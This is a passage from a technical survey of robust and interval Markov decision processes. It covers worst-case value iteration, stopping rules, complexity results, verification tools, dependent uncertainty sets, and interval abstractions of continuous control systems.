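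Robust value iteration can also compute the probability of reaching such a state. The target states get the value 1, with no other rewards and no discounting.

The combined model contains a copy of each location for each stage, and the worst-case computation may use different probabilities in each copy. If the true probability of slipping at a location is the same with and without the sample, the computed bound is still valid but may be lower than necessary.

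### Intervals that contain zero

A lower bound of zero can change the worst case, as in the earlier example of retrying until a job succeeds. Without discounting, a robot that keeps trying to open a door eventually gets through with probability 1 if each attempt has a success probability between 0.001 and 0.2. If the lower bound is 0, the lower probability of ever getting through is also 0, and the states behind the door may be unreachable.

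Discounting removes the jump. Suppose getting through earns 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the lower bound on the probability of getting through on each attempt is 0.001, the worst-case value is about 0.009, and if the bound is 0, the value is 0. Limiting the task to a few attempts also removes the jump.

Many methods avoid the jump by assuming *constant support*, the condition from the last section that the modeller knows which next states are possible. Intervals learned from data can violate this assumption, because the exact interval for a transition that never occurred in the data starts at 0.

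For sets with curved boundaries, allowing a transition probability to be zero can even leave nature without a best choice. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) gives an example in which a system reaches a goal with probability $p$, reaches a dead end with probability $p^2$, and otherwise tries again. Its overall chance of reaching the goal is $1/(1+p)$ if $p$ is positive, but 0 if $p$ is 0. If nature is maximizing this chance, a smaller positive $p$ is always better, but $p = 0$ is the worst choice. Intervals don't have this problem, because some corner of the set is always optimal for nature.

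### Knowing when to stop

After a round of value iteration with discount factor $\gamma$, the remaining error is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change in that round, or nine times when $\gamma = 0.9$. A solver can stop once this bound is small enough. Without discounting, the largest change gives no such bound.

Suppose a component fails with probability up to 0.0000005 at each step and runs indefinitely. In the worst case, it is certain to fail eventually. Value iteration starts with a failure probability of 0 and raises it to 0.0000005 in the first round. A solver that stops when no value changes by more than 0.000001 would stop there and return 0.0000005, although the correct answer is 1.

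Values that start at 0 approach the answer from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. This only makes the guarantee too cautious if the value is the probability of completing a task, but it makes the system look safer than it is if the value is the probability of an accident.

The remedy is to compute a second sequence of values that approaches the answer from above, and to stop when the two sequences are close enough. The true value lies between them after every round, so a user who stops early still knows how large the error could be. In the component example, narrowing the gap to one in a million would take about 28 million rounds.

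The upper values can get stuck, however. Suppose a robot can walk back and forth between two ends of a corridor indefinitely, and can leave from the right end, which gets it to its goal with probability 0.7. If both ends start with an upper value of 1, each keeps that value because the robot can walk to the other end, so the upper values never fall to 0.7. Merging the two ends into one state and deleting the moves between them fixes this, because leaving is then the only action.

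Merging is correct only if nature cannot block the moves. If walking right succeeds with a probability between 0 and 0.9, nature can set the probability to 0 and hold the robot at the left end forever. The left end is then worth 0 and the right end 0.7, so the two can't be merged. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that merging works under constant support for total reward and, with a modification, for long-run average reward. When the set is given by linear inequalities and lacks constant support, their method for maximising total reward is still efficient and has a reliable stopping rule. For minimising total reward and for average reward, a reliable answer may require exponentially more work, though they conjecture that this extra work can be avoided.

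Their solver also never lists nature's options, whereas an earlier program by Chatterjee and colleagues wrote out every corner of each uncertainty set. The earlier program took 70 seconds on a contamination model with 75 states and ran out of memory with 100 states. The new solver took less than a second on both. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, it took 6 seconds, while the older program exceeded the 15-minute limit.

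Meggendorfer and colleagues also compared their solver with PRISM, a widely used program for verifying probabilistic models. PRISM stops when the values no longer change much, while their solver computes both bounds to within one in a million.

| Model | States | Two-sided solver | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| firewire | 46,878 | 78 s | 111 s |
| frozenlake | 22,500 | 52 s | 25 s |
| lake_swarm | 20,736 | 60 s | 68 s |
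| brp | 217,155 | 88 s | 40 s |

The two-sided solver, which gives the reliable answer, took at most about twice as long as PRISM and was faster on two of the four models. PRISM's answers agreed with it on all four, so PRISM's stopping rule did not lead to wrong answers here, but confirming this required the two-sided bounds.

### How hard the exact problem is

Suilen and Pérez settled much of the theory in April 2026. They asked whether some policy has a worst-case discounted reward of at least a given threshold, in a model whose uncertainty sets are described by linear inequalities. Earlier results had mostly covered approximate answers, sets with special shapes, or sets described by a list of their corners, which can be exponentially longer than the list of inequalities.

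- For rectangular sets, the problem is in NP, which means that a correct "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The proof is the policy itself, because computing the worst case of a fixed policy takes only polynomial time.
- If the discount factor is fixed in advance, robust policy iteration solves the problem in polynomial time.
- If the discount factor is part of the input, the problem is at least as hard as deciding who wins a *parity game*, a type of infinite game between two players on a graph. No polynomial-time algorithm for parity games was known, and Zhong and Ye still described the question as open in October 2026.
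- If nature's choices for different actions in the same state can depend on each other, the problem is in PSPACE. A computer can then solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, but may need exponential time. The best policy may also have to randomise.

The condition on the discount factor $\gamma$ matters in practice because designers of long-running systems want $\gamma$ close to 1. The guaranteed limit on the number of policy-iteration rounds grows slightly faster than $1/(1-\gamma)$. Changing $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.999999 adds only five digits to the input but raises this limit more than 100,000-fold. These designers therefore rely on the algorithm finishing in far fewer rounds than the limit.

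The results for a fixed policy also hold for the probability of reaching a target, provided the set has constant support. Suilen and Pérez leave open whether the problem becomes harder without constant support.

*Strongly polynomial* time is a stronger property than polynomial time because it also requires that the number of arithmetic operations not depend on how many digits the probabilities have. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs*, proved that policy iteration has this property for sets with the same margin on every probability of a transition. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) also covers L1 balls. Zhong and Ye extended the result to arbitrary intervals and Wasserstein balls. These results all hold for a fixed discount factor.

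Exact answers are useful because value iteration controls only the absolute error, as Asadi and colleagues point out. An answer accurate to within one in a million cannot distinguish a failure probability of one in a billion from one in ten million, although a regulator may accept only the first.

### What the tools accept

In 2024, Suilen and colleagues found that general-purpose software handled little beyond interval MDPs. The verification programs PRISM and Storm both accept basic interval models. PRISM makes them easier to write, while Storm has better support for models whose transition probabilities are formulas with unknown parameters.

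A third program stores the intervals as sparse matrices, which leave out impossible transitions, and can run on graphics processors. Its developers, Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, found in *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) that it ran two to four times faster than PRISM and another tool on an ordinary processor and used less memory. But it ran out of memory while loading each of the four models in the comparison with PRISM above. Meggendorfer and colleagues suspect the input format, since PRISM builds its models from a compact description, while the matrices list every possible transition. They draw no conclusion about which tool is better.

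| Tool | Uncertainty sets | Stopping rule in 2024 | Model sizes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | intervals, constant support | heuristic | 217,155 states in 40 s |
| Storm | intervals | – | – |
| IntervalMDP.jl | intervals | heuristic | out of memory at 20,736 states |
| Meggendorfer and colleagues' prototype | intervals, linear inequalities, L1, L2 and L∞ balls | two-sided | over 1 million states in under a minute |

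Anyone who receives a result from one of these tools should ask which stopping rule produced it. If the rule is heuristic and the accident probability was computed without discounting, the result is an estimate from below, so it cannot support a claim that the probability stays under a limit.

### Several agents moving at once

All of these models have one agent. In traffic or a warehouse, several agents choose at the same moment without knowing each other's choices. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) adds intervals to models of such settings. It covers games between two players, either of which can be a group of agents acting together.

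If the players have opposite goals, nature chooses the probabilities that help the opponent most. Suppose a robot picks one of two doors while an opponent picks one to block. The robot gets through the unblocked door with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and through the blocked one with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Nature sets these to 0.8 and 0.1. A robot that always picks the same door is guaranteed only a 0.1 probability of getting through, because the opponent can block that door. A robot that tosses a fair coin is guaranteed $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45$.

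In every state and every round, the algorithm by He and Parker sorts to find the worst probabilities for each combination of actions, then solves the resulting table of values as a small game by linear programming. They prove that it makes no difference whether nature chooses before or after the players. In their experiments, the largest models had over 2 million states, and adding intervals roughly doubled the running time at most. On one model with 1.2 million states, the interval version was faster because it converged in fewer rounds.

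Agents with separate goals are harder to analyse. The usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A robust equilibrium must remain a Nash equilibrium under every choice of probabilities in the intervals. It may not exist, even if there is an equilibrium for each choice separately. The algorithm lists the candidate equilibria in each state, discards those that fail under some choice of probabilities, and ends without an answer if none are left. The largest model it solved within two hours had 413,035 states. Solving it took 3,306 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for the version with exact probabilities.

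Here, nature minimises the players' total reward, so the figure for each player is not that player's own worst case. An engineer who needs a bound for one robot can treat all the other players as its opponent. The faster algorithm then applies again, but the bound is more pessimistic. Both versions of the algorithm assume constant support.

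## When uncertain probabilities depend on one another

Robust value iteration finds the worst distribution for each state and action separately. This is correct if the distributions can vary independently, but one unknown often affects many transitions. The grip of a robot's tyres, for example, sets its chance of slipping at every icy location and every speed. A model with a separate interval for each of these probabilities lets the tyres grip well at one location and badly at the next, even if the ice is the same.

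### Three kinds of dependence

Suilen and colleagues distinguish three cases. Suppose a robot in one state can take action $a$, which succeeds with probability $x$, or action $b$, which succeeds with probability $y$. In another state it has only one action, which succeeds with probability $z$.

- If $x$, $y$ and $z$ can each be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, the set is *rectangular*. The literature also calls it (s,a)-rectangular, because nature chooses independently at each state and action.
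- If $x$ lies between 0.1 and 0.4, $y = 2x$ and $z$ still varies freely, the set is *s-rectangular*. Nature's choices for two actions in the same state depend on each other, but its choices in different states do not.
- If $y = 2x$ and also $z = x$, the choices are linked across states, and the set is *non-rectangular*.

Grand-Clément explains why independence between states is useful. Once the agent's policy is fixed, nature faces an MDP in which its action in each state is a choice of transition probabilities and its reward is the agent's loss. In any MDP, the action taken in one state does not limit the actions available in another, so the Bellman equation can optimise one state at a time. Rectangular and s-rectangular sets meet this condition because nature's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in others. Lowering the value of one state can then only lower the values of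 the states that lead to it, so the local minima combine into a single model that is worst for the agent from every state. In a linked set, the local minima may come from different models that cannot all be true.

### The cost of dropping a link

Suppose a system must pass two gates in a row, the first with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, where $p$ lies in [0.1, 0.9]. For example, changing one sensor setting might make the first gate easier to pass and the second harder. The probability of passing both is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at either end of the range and 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, so the true success probability lies in [0.09, 0.25].

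An interval MDP gives each gate its own interval from 0.1 to 0.9. The worst case is 0.1 at both gates, which requires $p = 0.1$ at the first and $p = 0.9$ at the second. Multiplying them gives 0.01, although no single value of $p$ produces it. The best case, $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, also combines two different values of $p$, so the interval MDP gives [0.01, 0.81].

The wider answer is still a sound bound, because the set in which the two probabilities vary freely contains every pair $(p, 1-p)$. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that dropping the link gives nature more power in the game against the agent, which can lower the agent's guaranteed value but cannot raise it.

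A loose bound can still lead to a worse decision. If another route succeeds with probability 0.05, maximin on the interval MDP selects it over the gates, because the interval MDP's lower bound for the gates is only 0.01. The gates would have succeeded with probability at least 0.09.

Here, "independent" means that nature chooses each probability separately. Allowing this widens the set and needs no evidence. Evidence is needed to assume that two components fail independently, because that assumption narrows the set. It is unsafe to assume a link between the probabilities that does not exist. If both gates in fact have probability 0.1, the system succeeds with probability 0.01, so the bound of 0.09 is false.

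### What nature sees and when it chooses

In an s-rectangular set, the worst case also depends on whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing the probabilities. Suppose action $a$ leads to an outcome worth 50 with probability $x$ and one worth 100 otherwise, while action $b$ leads to the outcome worth 100 with probability $x$ and the one worth 50 otherwise. The same $x$, between 0.1 and 0.9, applies to both actions.

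If nature sees the action, it sets $x$ to 0.9 after $a$ and to 0.1 after $b$. Either way the expected reward is $0.9 \times 50 + 0.1 \times 100 = 55$. If nature does not see the action, its best choice is $x = 0.5$, and the expected reward is 75. Suilen and colleagues give these two values for this example.

The agent has to toss a fair coin between $a$ and $b$ to secure the 75. The expected rewards of the two actions add up to 150 for every $x$, so their average is always 75. An agent that always takes $a$ is guaranteed only 55, because the worst case is computed against its known policy. Work on s-rectangular sets assumes, often implicitly, that nature cannot see the last action. The assumption is reasonable if $x$ is a physical constant. If $x$ describes an opponent who watches the robot move and then responds, the agent is guaranteed only 55.

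It also matters how often nature chooses the transition probabilities. Uncertainty is *static* if nature chooses them once for the whole run, and *dynamic* if it can choose again at every step. Iyengar showed that this makes no difference for rectangular sets and discounted rewards, because nature's problem is then itself an MDP, in which one fixed choice for each state is optimal.

This equivalence can fail when a job has a fixed number of steps, because the worst probability early on may differ from the worst one near the end. It also fails for linked sets. If $p$ can change between the two gates, the worst case has $p = 0.1$ at the first and $p = 0.9$ at the second, which gives 0.01 again. The bound of 0.09 therefore holds only if $p$ stays fixed during each run.

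### How hard linked sets are

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem published the standard classification in 2013 for discounted rewards under static uncertainty. For s-rectangular sets, it assumes that nature cannot see the last action. The table gives their results as Suilen and colleagues summarise them. Stationary policies depend only on the current state. The last column concerns the worst case of a given policy, not finding the best policy.

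| Uncertainty set | Type of policy that suffices | Computing a policy's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, rectangular | stationary, deterministic | polynomial |
| Convex, s-rectangular | stationary, randomised | polynomial |
| Convex, non-rectangular | history-dependent, randomised | NP-hard |
| Nonconvex, rectangular | stationary, deterministic | NP-hard |
| Nonconvex, s-rectangular | history-dependent, randomised | NP-hard |
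| Nonconvex, non-rectangular | history-dependent, randomised | NP-hard |

Two of these entries need qualifying. Suilen and Pérez, whose results on exact answers appeared in the last section, say the earlier polynomial-time results were for approximate answers and treated the precision and the discount factor as constants. Exact answers are awkward for s-rectangular sets partly because the best policy may need irrational probabilities. Grand-Clément gives a two-state example with a discount factor of 1/2 in which the best policy takes one action with probability $\sqrt{3} - 1$, about 0.73.

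The "NP-hard" entry for nonconvex rectangular sets is a worst-case result. Some of these sets are easy to handle, such as a short list of possible distributions for each state and action, because a solver can try every distribution on the list.

Linked sets can be hard even when they are convex and the agent has no decisions to make. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and coauthors that uses a map of $n$ cities with one-way roads between them. The state is the current city, and nature sets the probability of taking each road. As always, the probabilities of the roads out of each city add up to 1. The probabilities of the roads *into* each city must also add up to 1, which links the choices nature makes at different cities.

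The system starts in its home city and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is there, so nature minimizes the reward by making returns as rare as possible. The link keeps the average return time from exceeding $n$ steps. The discounted reward therefore cannot fall below $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and it reaches this value only if the system returns after exactly $n$ steps every time. Nature can arrange this if and only if some route visits every city once and then returns home. Deciding whether such a route exists is NP-hard, so computing the worst case is too.

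Researchers have since looked for linked sets that avoid this difficulty. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity* proposed a model in which every transition probability is a linear function of shared, uncertain factors. Such factor models are tractable only if the reward does not depend on the next state, and then they are equivalent to rectangular models. Wang and Si (2026) review other attempts in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*. Kumar and colleagues found a family of linked sets, bounded by an L1 distance, for which computing a policy's worst case takes polynomial time. Li and colleagues have a method that finds the true worst case for general linked sets, but it requires a lot of computation.

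### Finite lists and policies that learn

A *multi-environment MDP* is a finite list of MDPs with the same states, actions and rewards but different transition probabilities. One environment is chosen at the start and stays fixed. The transition probabilities are usually linked, because evidence about one helps identify the environment and therefore helps predict the others.

An example from Grand-Clément shows why policies for such lists need memory. A machine has two buttons, one that always leads to a reward of 1 and one that leads to nothing, and the agent does not know which is which. Each attempt takes two steps, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy without memory tosses a fair coin at every attempt, which guarantees an expected discounted reward of 2.37. An agent with memory can press a random button once, see whether it gives the reward, and then press the right one forever,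 which guarantees 4.29. An agent that knows the right button from the start gets 4.74.

If the modeller adds every mixture of the two environments, the set includes a machine on which each button gives a reward half the time. There is nothing to learn on that machine, so the guarantee falls back to 2.37. Adding all the mixtures, known as taking the convex hull, never changes the bounds on a single expected value, but here it reduces the guarantee by nearly half. The benefit of memory also disappears if the buttons can switch places between attempts.

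The identity of the environment is a hidden part of the state, so a multi-environment MDP is a special case of a *partially observable MDP*, in which the agent does not see the whole state. Existing solvers for partially observable MDPs can therefore maximise expected reward in a multi-environment MDP, given a weight for each environment. Suilen and colleagues report that requirements that must hold with probability 1 are easier to check in multi-environment MDPs than in partially observable MDPs in general. With two environments, an algorithm can check even complex requirements on infinite runs in polynomial time. With any number of environments, the problem is PSPACE-complete, even when the requirement is only to reach a target. In general partially observable MDPs, checking whether the agent can reach a target with probability 1 is harder still, and no algorithm can decide the complex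 requirements in every case.

*Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle, 2021) describes work that gives each model in the list a weight and maximises the weighted average value instead of the worst-case value. This problem is also NP-hard, and the resulting policy may do badly in a model with a small weight.

For systems that run indefinitely, learning can replace much of this computation. In the button example, an agent that doesn't know the right button misses at most one reward, which does not change the long-run average. Wang and Si prove a general version of this for linked sets in which the true model is chosen once and then stays fixed. A policy's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy for the true model. If a policy's expected regret per step shrinks to zero across the whole set, no policy has a higher guaranteed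 average reward. That guarantee equals the average reward an agent could get if it knew the worst model in advance.

To show that such policies exist, they assume, roughly, that the agent can always get back to any state that matters in the long run. They also construct a case where this condition fails and every policy's regret grows in proportion to time. An accident that destroys the machine can violate the condition, because the agent cannot learn from it and try again.

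A policy with a good long-run average can also have arbitrarily large losses early on. To prevent this, they propose a policy that starts with the best actions for the worst-case model and switches to trial-and-error learning only if tests show that the data contradict that model. This keeps the expected shortfall against the guaranteed average below a fixed limit over any number of steps. The method requires finding the worst-case model first, which can be hard for a linked set.

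### Parametric models ask a different question

A *parametric MDP* gives its transition probabilities as formulas with shared unknowns, such as the $p$ and $1-p$ of the two gates. With a range for each parameter $\theta$, it describes a set of models just as a robust MDP does. The usual question about it, called *parameter synthesis*, reverses the order of the quantifiers:

$$\text{robust planning: } \exists\, \pi \;\; \forall\, \theta, \qquad \text{parameter synthesis: } \exists\, \theta \;\; \forall\, \pi.$$

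Robust planning looks for one policy $\pi$ that meets the requirement for every parameter value, whereas parameter synthesis looks for one parameter value at which every policy meets it. If the two gates must succeed with probability at least 0.2, synthesis can find a suitable value, because $p = 0.5$ gives 0.25. No policy is robust, however, because $p = 0.1$ gives 0.09. Synthesis suits a designer who can set $p$, but finding a suitable value does not guarantee that the requirement will be met when $p$ is an unknown fact about the world.

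Synthesis is hard as well. For policies that fix one action in each state, synthesis is NP-complete if the number of parameters is fixed in advance. If the number is not fixed, it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

### A loose bound or a longer computation

A modeller who knows that some uncertain probabilities depend on one another can start by ignoring the dependence, since an interval MDP takes little computation to solve and its bound is sound. If the bound meets the requirement, the modeller can stop there. Otherwise, the modeller can add part of the dependence to the model, as Schnitzer and colleagues do with data on shared parameters. The table shows their bounds on the probability that the optimal policy meets its requirement in their largest aircraft model, which has 294,458 states.

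| Use of the shared parameters | Bounds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pool data for identical formulas only | 0.628 to 0.920 | 11.5 min |
| Also tighten each interval | 0.754 to 0.850 | 14.7 min |
| Also keep links between outcomes of the same action | 0.769 to 0.838 | 74.4 min |

Tightening the intervals took about three extra minutes and brought most of the improvement. The third method took an hour longer and brought only a small gain, and it exceeded the two-hour limit on Mars rover models of every size. Even this method allows a parameter to take different values at different states and actions, so none of the three solves the fully linked problem.

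The modeller can also split the range of a shared parameter. For the two gates, the modeller can cut [0.1, 0.9] into eight pieces of width 0.1, ignore the link between the probabilities only within each piece, and take the lowest and highest results across all the pieces. The piece from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a lower bound of $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$, and the piece from 0.4 to 0.5 gives an upper bound of $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$. The combined bounds, [0.08, 0.30], are close to the true range of [0.09, 0.25].

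When the agent has decisions to make, the modeller must check the same policy on every piece. Choosing a new policy for each piece would assume that the agent knows which piece contains the true value. The number of pieces also grows quickly with the number of parameters. Splitting the range of each of the aircraft model's six parameters into eight would give 262,144 pieces, each with its own interval MDP to solve.

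## Turning continuous dynamics into an interval model

Every model so far has had finitely many states, but a drone's position and speed vary continuously. Engineers can still use interval MDPs if they divide the space of positions and speeds into cells and treat each cell as one state. The resulting model, called an *abstraction*, leaves out where in a cell the drone is, so its intervals must contain the transition probabilities from every point in the cell.

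### From cells to intervals

Suppose a robot moves along a track divided into cells one metre long. The command "forward" moves it one metre plus an error uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5 metres. From the near end of the first cell, the robot lands in the second cell with probability 0.5. From the middle it is certain to land there, and from the far end the probability is 0.5 again. The interval for this transition therefore runs from 0.5 to 1. The probabilities of staying in the first cell and of overshooting into the third each lie between 0 and 0.5.

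The general construction has five steps:

1. Choose a bounded region of the state space and divide it into cells. Add one *absorbing* state, which the system can never leave, for everything outside the region, and treat it as unsafe.
2. Count a cell as a goal only if it lies wholly inside the goal region, and as unsafe if any part of it is unsafe.
3. For each cell and action, bound the probability of landing in each other cell from below and above, over all starting points in the cell.
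4. Solve the interval MDP with robust value iteration. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) points to the implementations in PRISM and Storm.
5. At run time, measure the state, look up its cell and apply the action that the policy selects there.

An action can be a fixed control input, such as "forward", or a target to steer towards. With a target, the controller computes a different input at each point of the cell, so that without noise the system would land in the target region. This removes much of the spread in where the system lands from different starting points, but it works only if the system can reach the target from every point in the cell.

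### Why the bound carries over

Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, call an abstraction *sound* if, for every point of a safe cell and every action, the true probabilities of landing in each cell belong to the uncertainty set for that cell and action. Let $\sigma$ be a policy for a sound interval MDP and $\kappa$ the controller that applies it to the continuous system. Then

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \Pr\nolimits_{\sigma,P}(\text{reach the goal safely}) \;\le\; \Pr\nolimits_{\kappa}(\text{reach the goal safely}).$$

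The interval model's worst case can be no better than the real system, because the intervals contain the system's true transition probabilities at every step. The model must allow different probabilities each time the system enters a cell, because it can enter at different points. This also makes the bound loose, since the worst case can combine points that no single run would visit.

The theorem assumes that the noise at each step is independent of the past and always has the same distribution, and that the controller measures the state accurately. It covers only the instants at which the controller acts, so a robot that passes through a thin wall between two of those instants counts as safe.

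Bounding the probabilities over a whole cell also requires some knowledge of the dynamics. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers known linear dynamics with an unknown noise distribution, and unknown nonlinear dynamics with a known upper limit on their *Lipschitz constant*, which bounds how far apart two nearby states can move in one step. Simulations alone cannot establish that limit, because the dynamics could change sharply between the simulated points.

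Small errors in step 2 can also invalidate the theorem. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) describes the step correctly in words, but its printed formula counts every cell that touches the goal region. A program that followed the formula could count successes the system never achieves.

### Cells, noise and parameters

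The intervals are wide for three different reasons, and each has its own remedy. Cells have a size, the noise distribution may be unknown, and so may physical constants such as a drone's mass. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, handle all three for linear systems. They plan with a nominal model that has no noise and a fixed guess for each constant, and then correct for what the model leaves out:

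$$\text{next state} \;\in\; T + \Delta + w.$$

$T$ is the target region, often about the size of a cell. $\Delta$ contains every error that a wrong guess about the constants could cause, and $w$ is the noise. For a given $w$, the right-hand side is a box guaranteed to contain the next state.

If engineers can sample the noise, they can bound the transition probabilities by counting boxes. Each sample shifts the box to a new place. A box that lies wholly inside a cell $s'$ counts towards the lower bound for that cell, and a box that at least touches $s'$ counts towards the upper bound:

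$$\Pr(\text{box inside } s') \;\le\; P(s,a,s') \;\le\; \Pr(\text{box touches } s').$$

Each of the two outer probabilities is the unknown success probability of a yes-or-no trial, so binomial confidence intervals and the union bound apply as before. Because the noise has the same distribution everywhere, the same set of samples can be used for every transition in the model.

Suppose that out of 1,000 boxes, 300 lie inside the cell and another 120 overlap its edge. With a permitted error of 0.0005, the Clopper–Pearson limits give an interval from about 0.25 to 0.48. With 10,000 samples in the same proportions, the interval narrows to between 0.28 and 0.44. More samples cannot narrow it beyond 0.30 to 0.42, because the share of boxes that overlap the edge, 12%, depends on the size of the boxes. Only smaller cells or better knowledge of the constants can reduce that share.

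The drone experiment by Badings and colleagues shows that leaving out $\Delta$ can make a guarantee fail. The drone's mass lies between 0.75 and 1.25 kg, and it must reach a target position within 12 steps without exceeding a speed limit. With 480 cells and 20,000 noise samples, the computation took about three seconds. In simulations, the controller that allowed for the uncertain mass met its guarantee from every starting state, even for masses somewhat outside the stated range. A controller planned for exactly 1 kg fell short of its guarantee from 6% of starting states when the mass was at the edge of the range.

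### Results with two state variables

Nazeri and colleagues extended the counting method to nonlinear systems and tested it on three benchmarks, each with two state variables. The table shows the guaranteed probability of completing the task from one starting state, at 95% confidence.

| System | States | Transitions | Time to build | Bound, 1,000 samples | Bound, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
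| Pendulum | 322 | 108,193 | 10 min | 0.343 | 0.761 |
| Oscillator | 1,602 | 669,727 | 55 min | 0.225 | 0.471 |
| Car parking | 1,602 | 452,574 | 24 min | 0.016 | 0.572 |

Building the models on a 32-core computer took nearly all the time, and PRISM solved each one in about six seconds or less. The car needs many samples partly because its permitted error of 0.05 is split across 452,574 transitions, or about one in nine million for each. In addition to the noise samples, the program needed data on which targets the car could steer to. It got this by simulating the noise-free dynamics from 49 points in each cell with 147 inputs at each point, about 11.5 million steps in all.

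The statistical method used to compute the intervals also affected the results. The car's bound at 10,000 samples was 0.572 with Clopper–Pearson and 0.490 with the scenario approach, which earlier work on abstraction had used.

A grid can also fail because it leaves the controller with no available actions. *Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (Coppola, Peruffo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 2,500 cells and tightly limited inputs. The system can reach the centre of any one target cell from only part of each starting cell, so no action is available anywhere and the model is useless. If an action may aim for either of two neighbouring cells, the system can reach one of them from every point in the starting cell. The resulting model has 42,391 transitions and gives useful bounds, though its confidence level is only about 88%.

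Coppola and colleagues tried five grids on a second system. The single-target method produced no usable model with 121 or 225 cells, while the two-target method worked on all five, taking 8 to 44 seconds. The two-target method guaranteed a probability of success above zero for 62% of the states on the coarsest grid, 68.5% with 400 cells and 66.9% with 484. The permitted error per interval stayed fixed, so the total error rose from 0.0006 to 0.05 as the number of cells increased.

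### Growth with dimension

With 100 cells per axis, two state variables give 10,000 states and six give a trillion. The number of transitions grows even faster, because noise that spreads the system over five cells along each axis gives each state 25 possible next cells in two dimensions and 15,625 in six.

| State variables | States | Next cells per action | Transitions per action |
|---|---|---|---|
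| 2 | 10,000 | 25 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 1 million | 125 | 125 million |
| 4 | 100 million | 625 | 62.5 billion |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 15,625 | about 16 quadrillion |

Storing one eight-byte value for each state of the six-variable model would take eight terabytes. Halving the cell width would multiply the number of states by 64 and the number of transitions by 4,096. A drone that moves in three dimensions already needs six variables, three for position and three for velocity, and modeling its tilt would add more.

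Data requirements can grow in the same way. Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing MDP Abstractions Using Data with Formal Guarantees*, assume no equations for the dynamics. They needed 553,559 sampled states for a jet engine compressor with two state variables. By their formula, the same settings with six variables would require more than $10^{15}$ samples.

Their guarantee for the compressor is also weak. It allows the real state and the finite model's state to drift up to 0.7 apart within five steps, but the safe region is a square only 1 wide, so the real state could be outside even when the model's state is at the centre. When they use intervals, they also subtract an error term proportional to the number of cells. With 10,000 cells and five steps, keeping this term at 0.1 would require estimating every transition probability to within one in a million. Solving the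 interval MDP directly avoids this term because nature's choices already include the estimation errors.

Badings and colleagues also controlled the temperature of a building with five rooms and ten state variables. Even a two-room version exceeded the computer's memory on their coarsest grid, so they modelled each room separately and treated heat from the neighbouring rooms as an unknown disturbance. This took between 5.6 seconds and 8 minutes, depending on the grid. On the finest grid, allowing for uncertain radiator power raised the number of transitions from 52 million to 82 million.

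### Sets that fit the dynamics better

Gracia and Lahijanian get better results from the same grid by replacing the intervals. They assume the noise distribution is known and divide the noise into pieces. One example has five equally likely pieces. The first moves the system into cell 1 or 2, the second into cell 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which moves it into cell 5 or 6.

No piece is certain to land in any particular cell, so every interval starts at 0. The upper bounds are 1/5 for cells 1 and 6 and 2/5 for the others. An interval MDP therefore lets nature put all the probability on cells 1, 2 and 3, although the fifth piece can never land there. In a *set-valued MDP*, nature has to place each piece in a cell that it can actually reach. The worst case is then

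$$\sum_{c} P(c) \min_{s' \in q(c)} \underline{V}(s'),$$

where $c$ runs over the pieces of noise and $q(c)$ contains the cells that piece $c$ can reach. If the six cells have values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the interval MDP gives a worst case of 0.24 and the set-valued MDP gives 0.40.

They prove that set-valued MDPs never give looser bounds than interval MDPs for the same division of the space and the noise. The table shows the average gap between the upper and lower bounds in some of their experiments, and the total running time on a single processor thread.

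| System | States | Pieces of noise | Interval MDP | Set-valued MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, 2 variables | 5,626 | 145 | 0.048 (19 min) | 0.020 (5 min) |
| Robot, 3 variables | 27,001 | 37 | 0.885 (7 min) | 0.558 (12 min) |
| Robot, 3 variables | 27,001 | 101 | 0.497 (13 min) | 0.260 (28 min) |
| Room temperatures, 4 variables | 20,737 | 257 | 0.150 (2 min) | 0.021 (7 min) |

The improvement is large, but the systems are still small. The four-variable model has only 12 cells per axis, and its controller was fixed in advance, so the program did not have to choose between actions.

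Another way to save states is to start with a coarse grid and split cells only where the bounds are too wide. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) applies this idea to systems with random timers. In one example, the true maximum probability of reaching a certain state is 1/8, but a coarse division gives 1/2. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that the error vanishes as the intervals shrink. It also shows that a finer division can give a worse bound if it drops one of the old boundaries.

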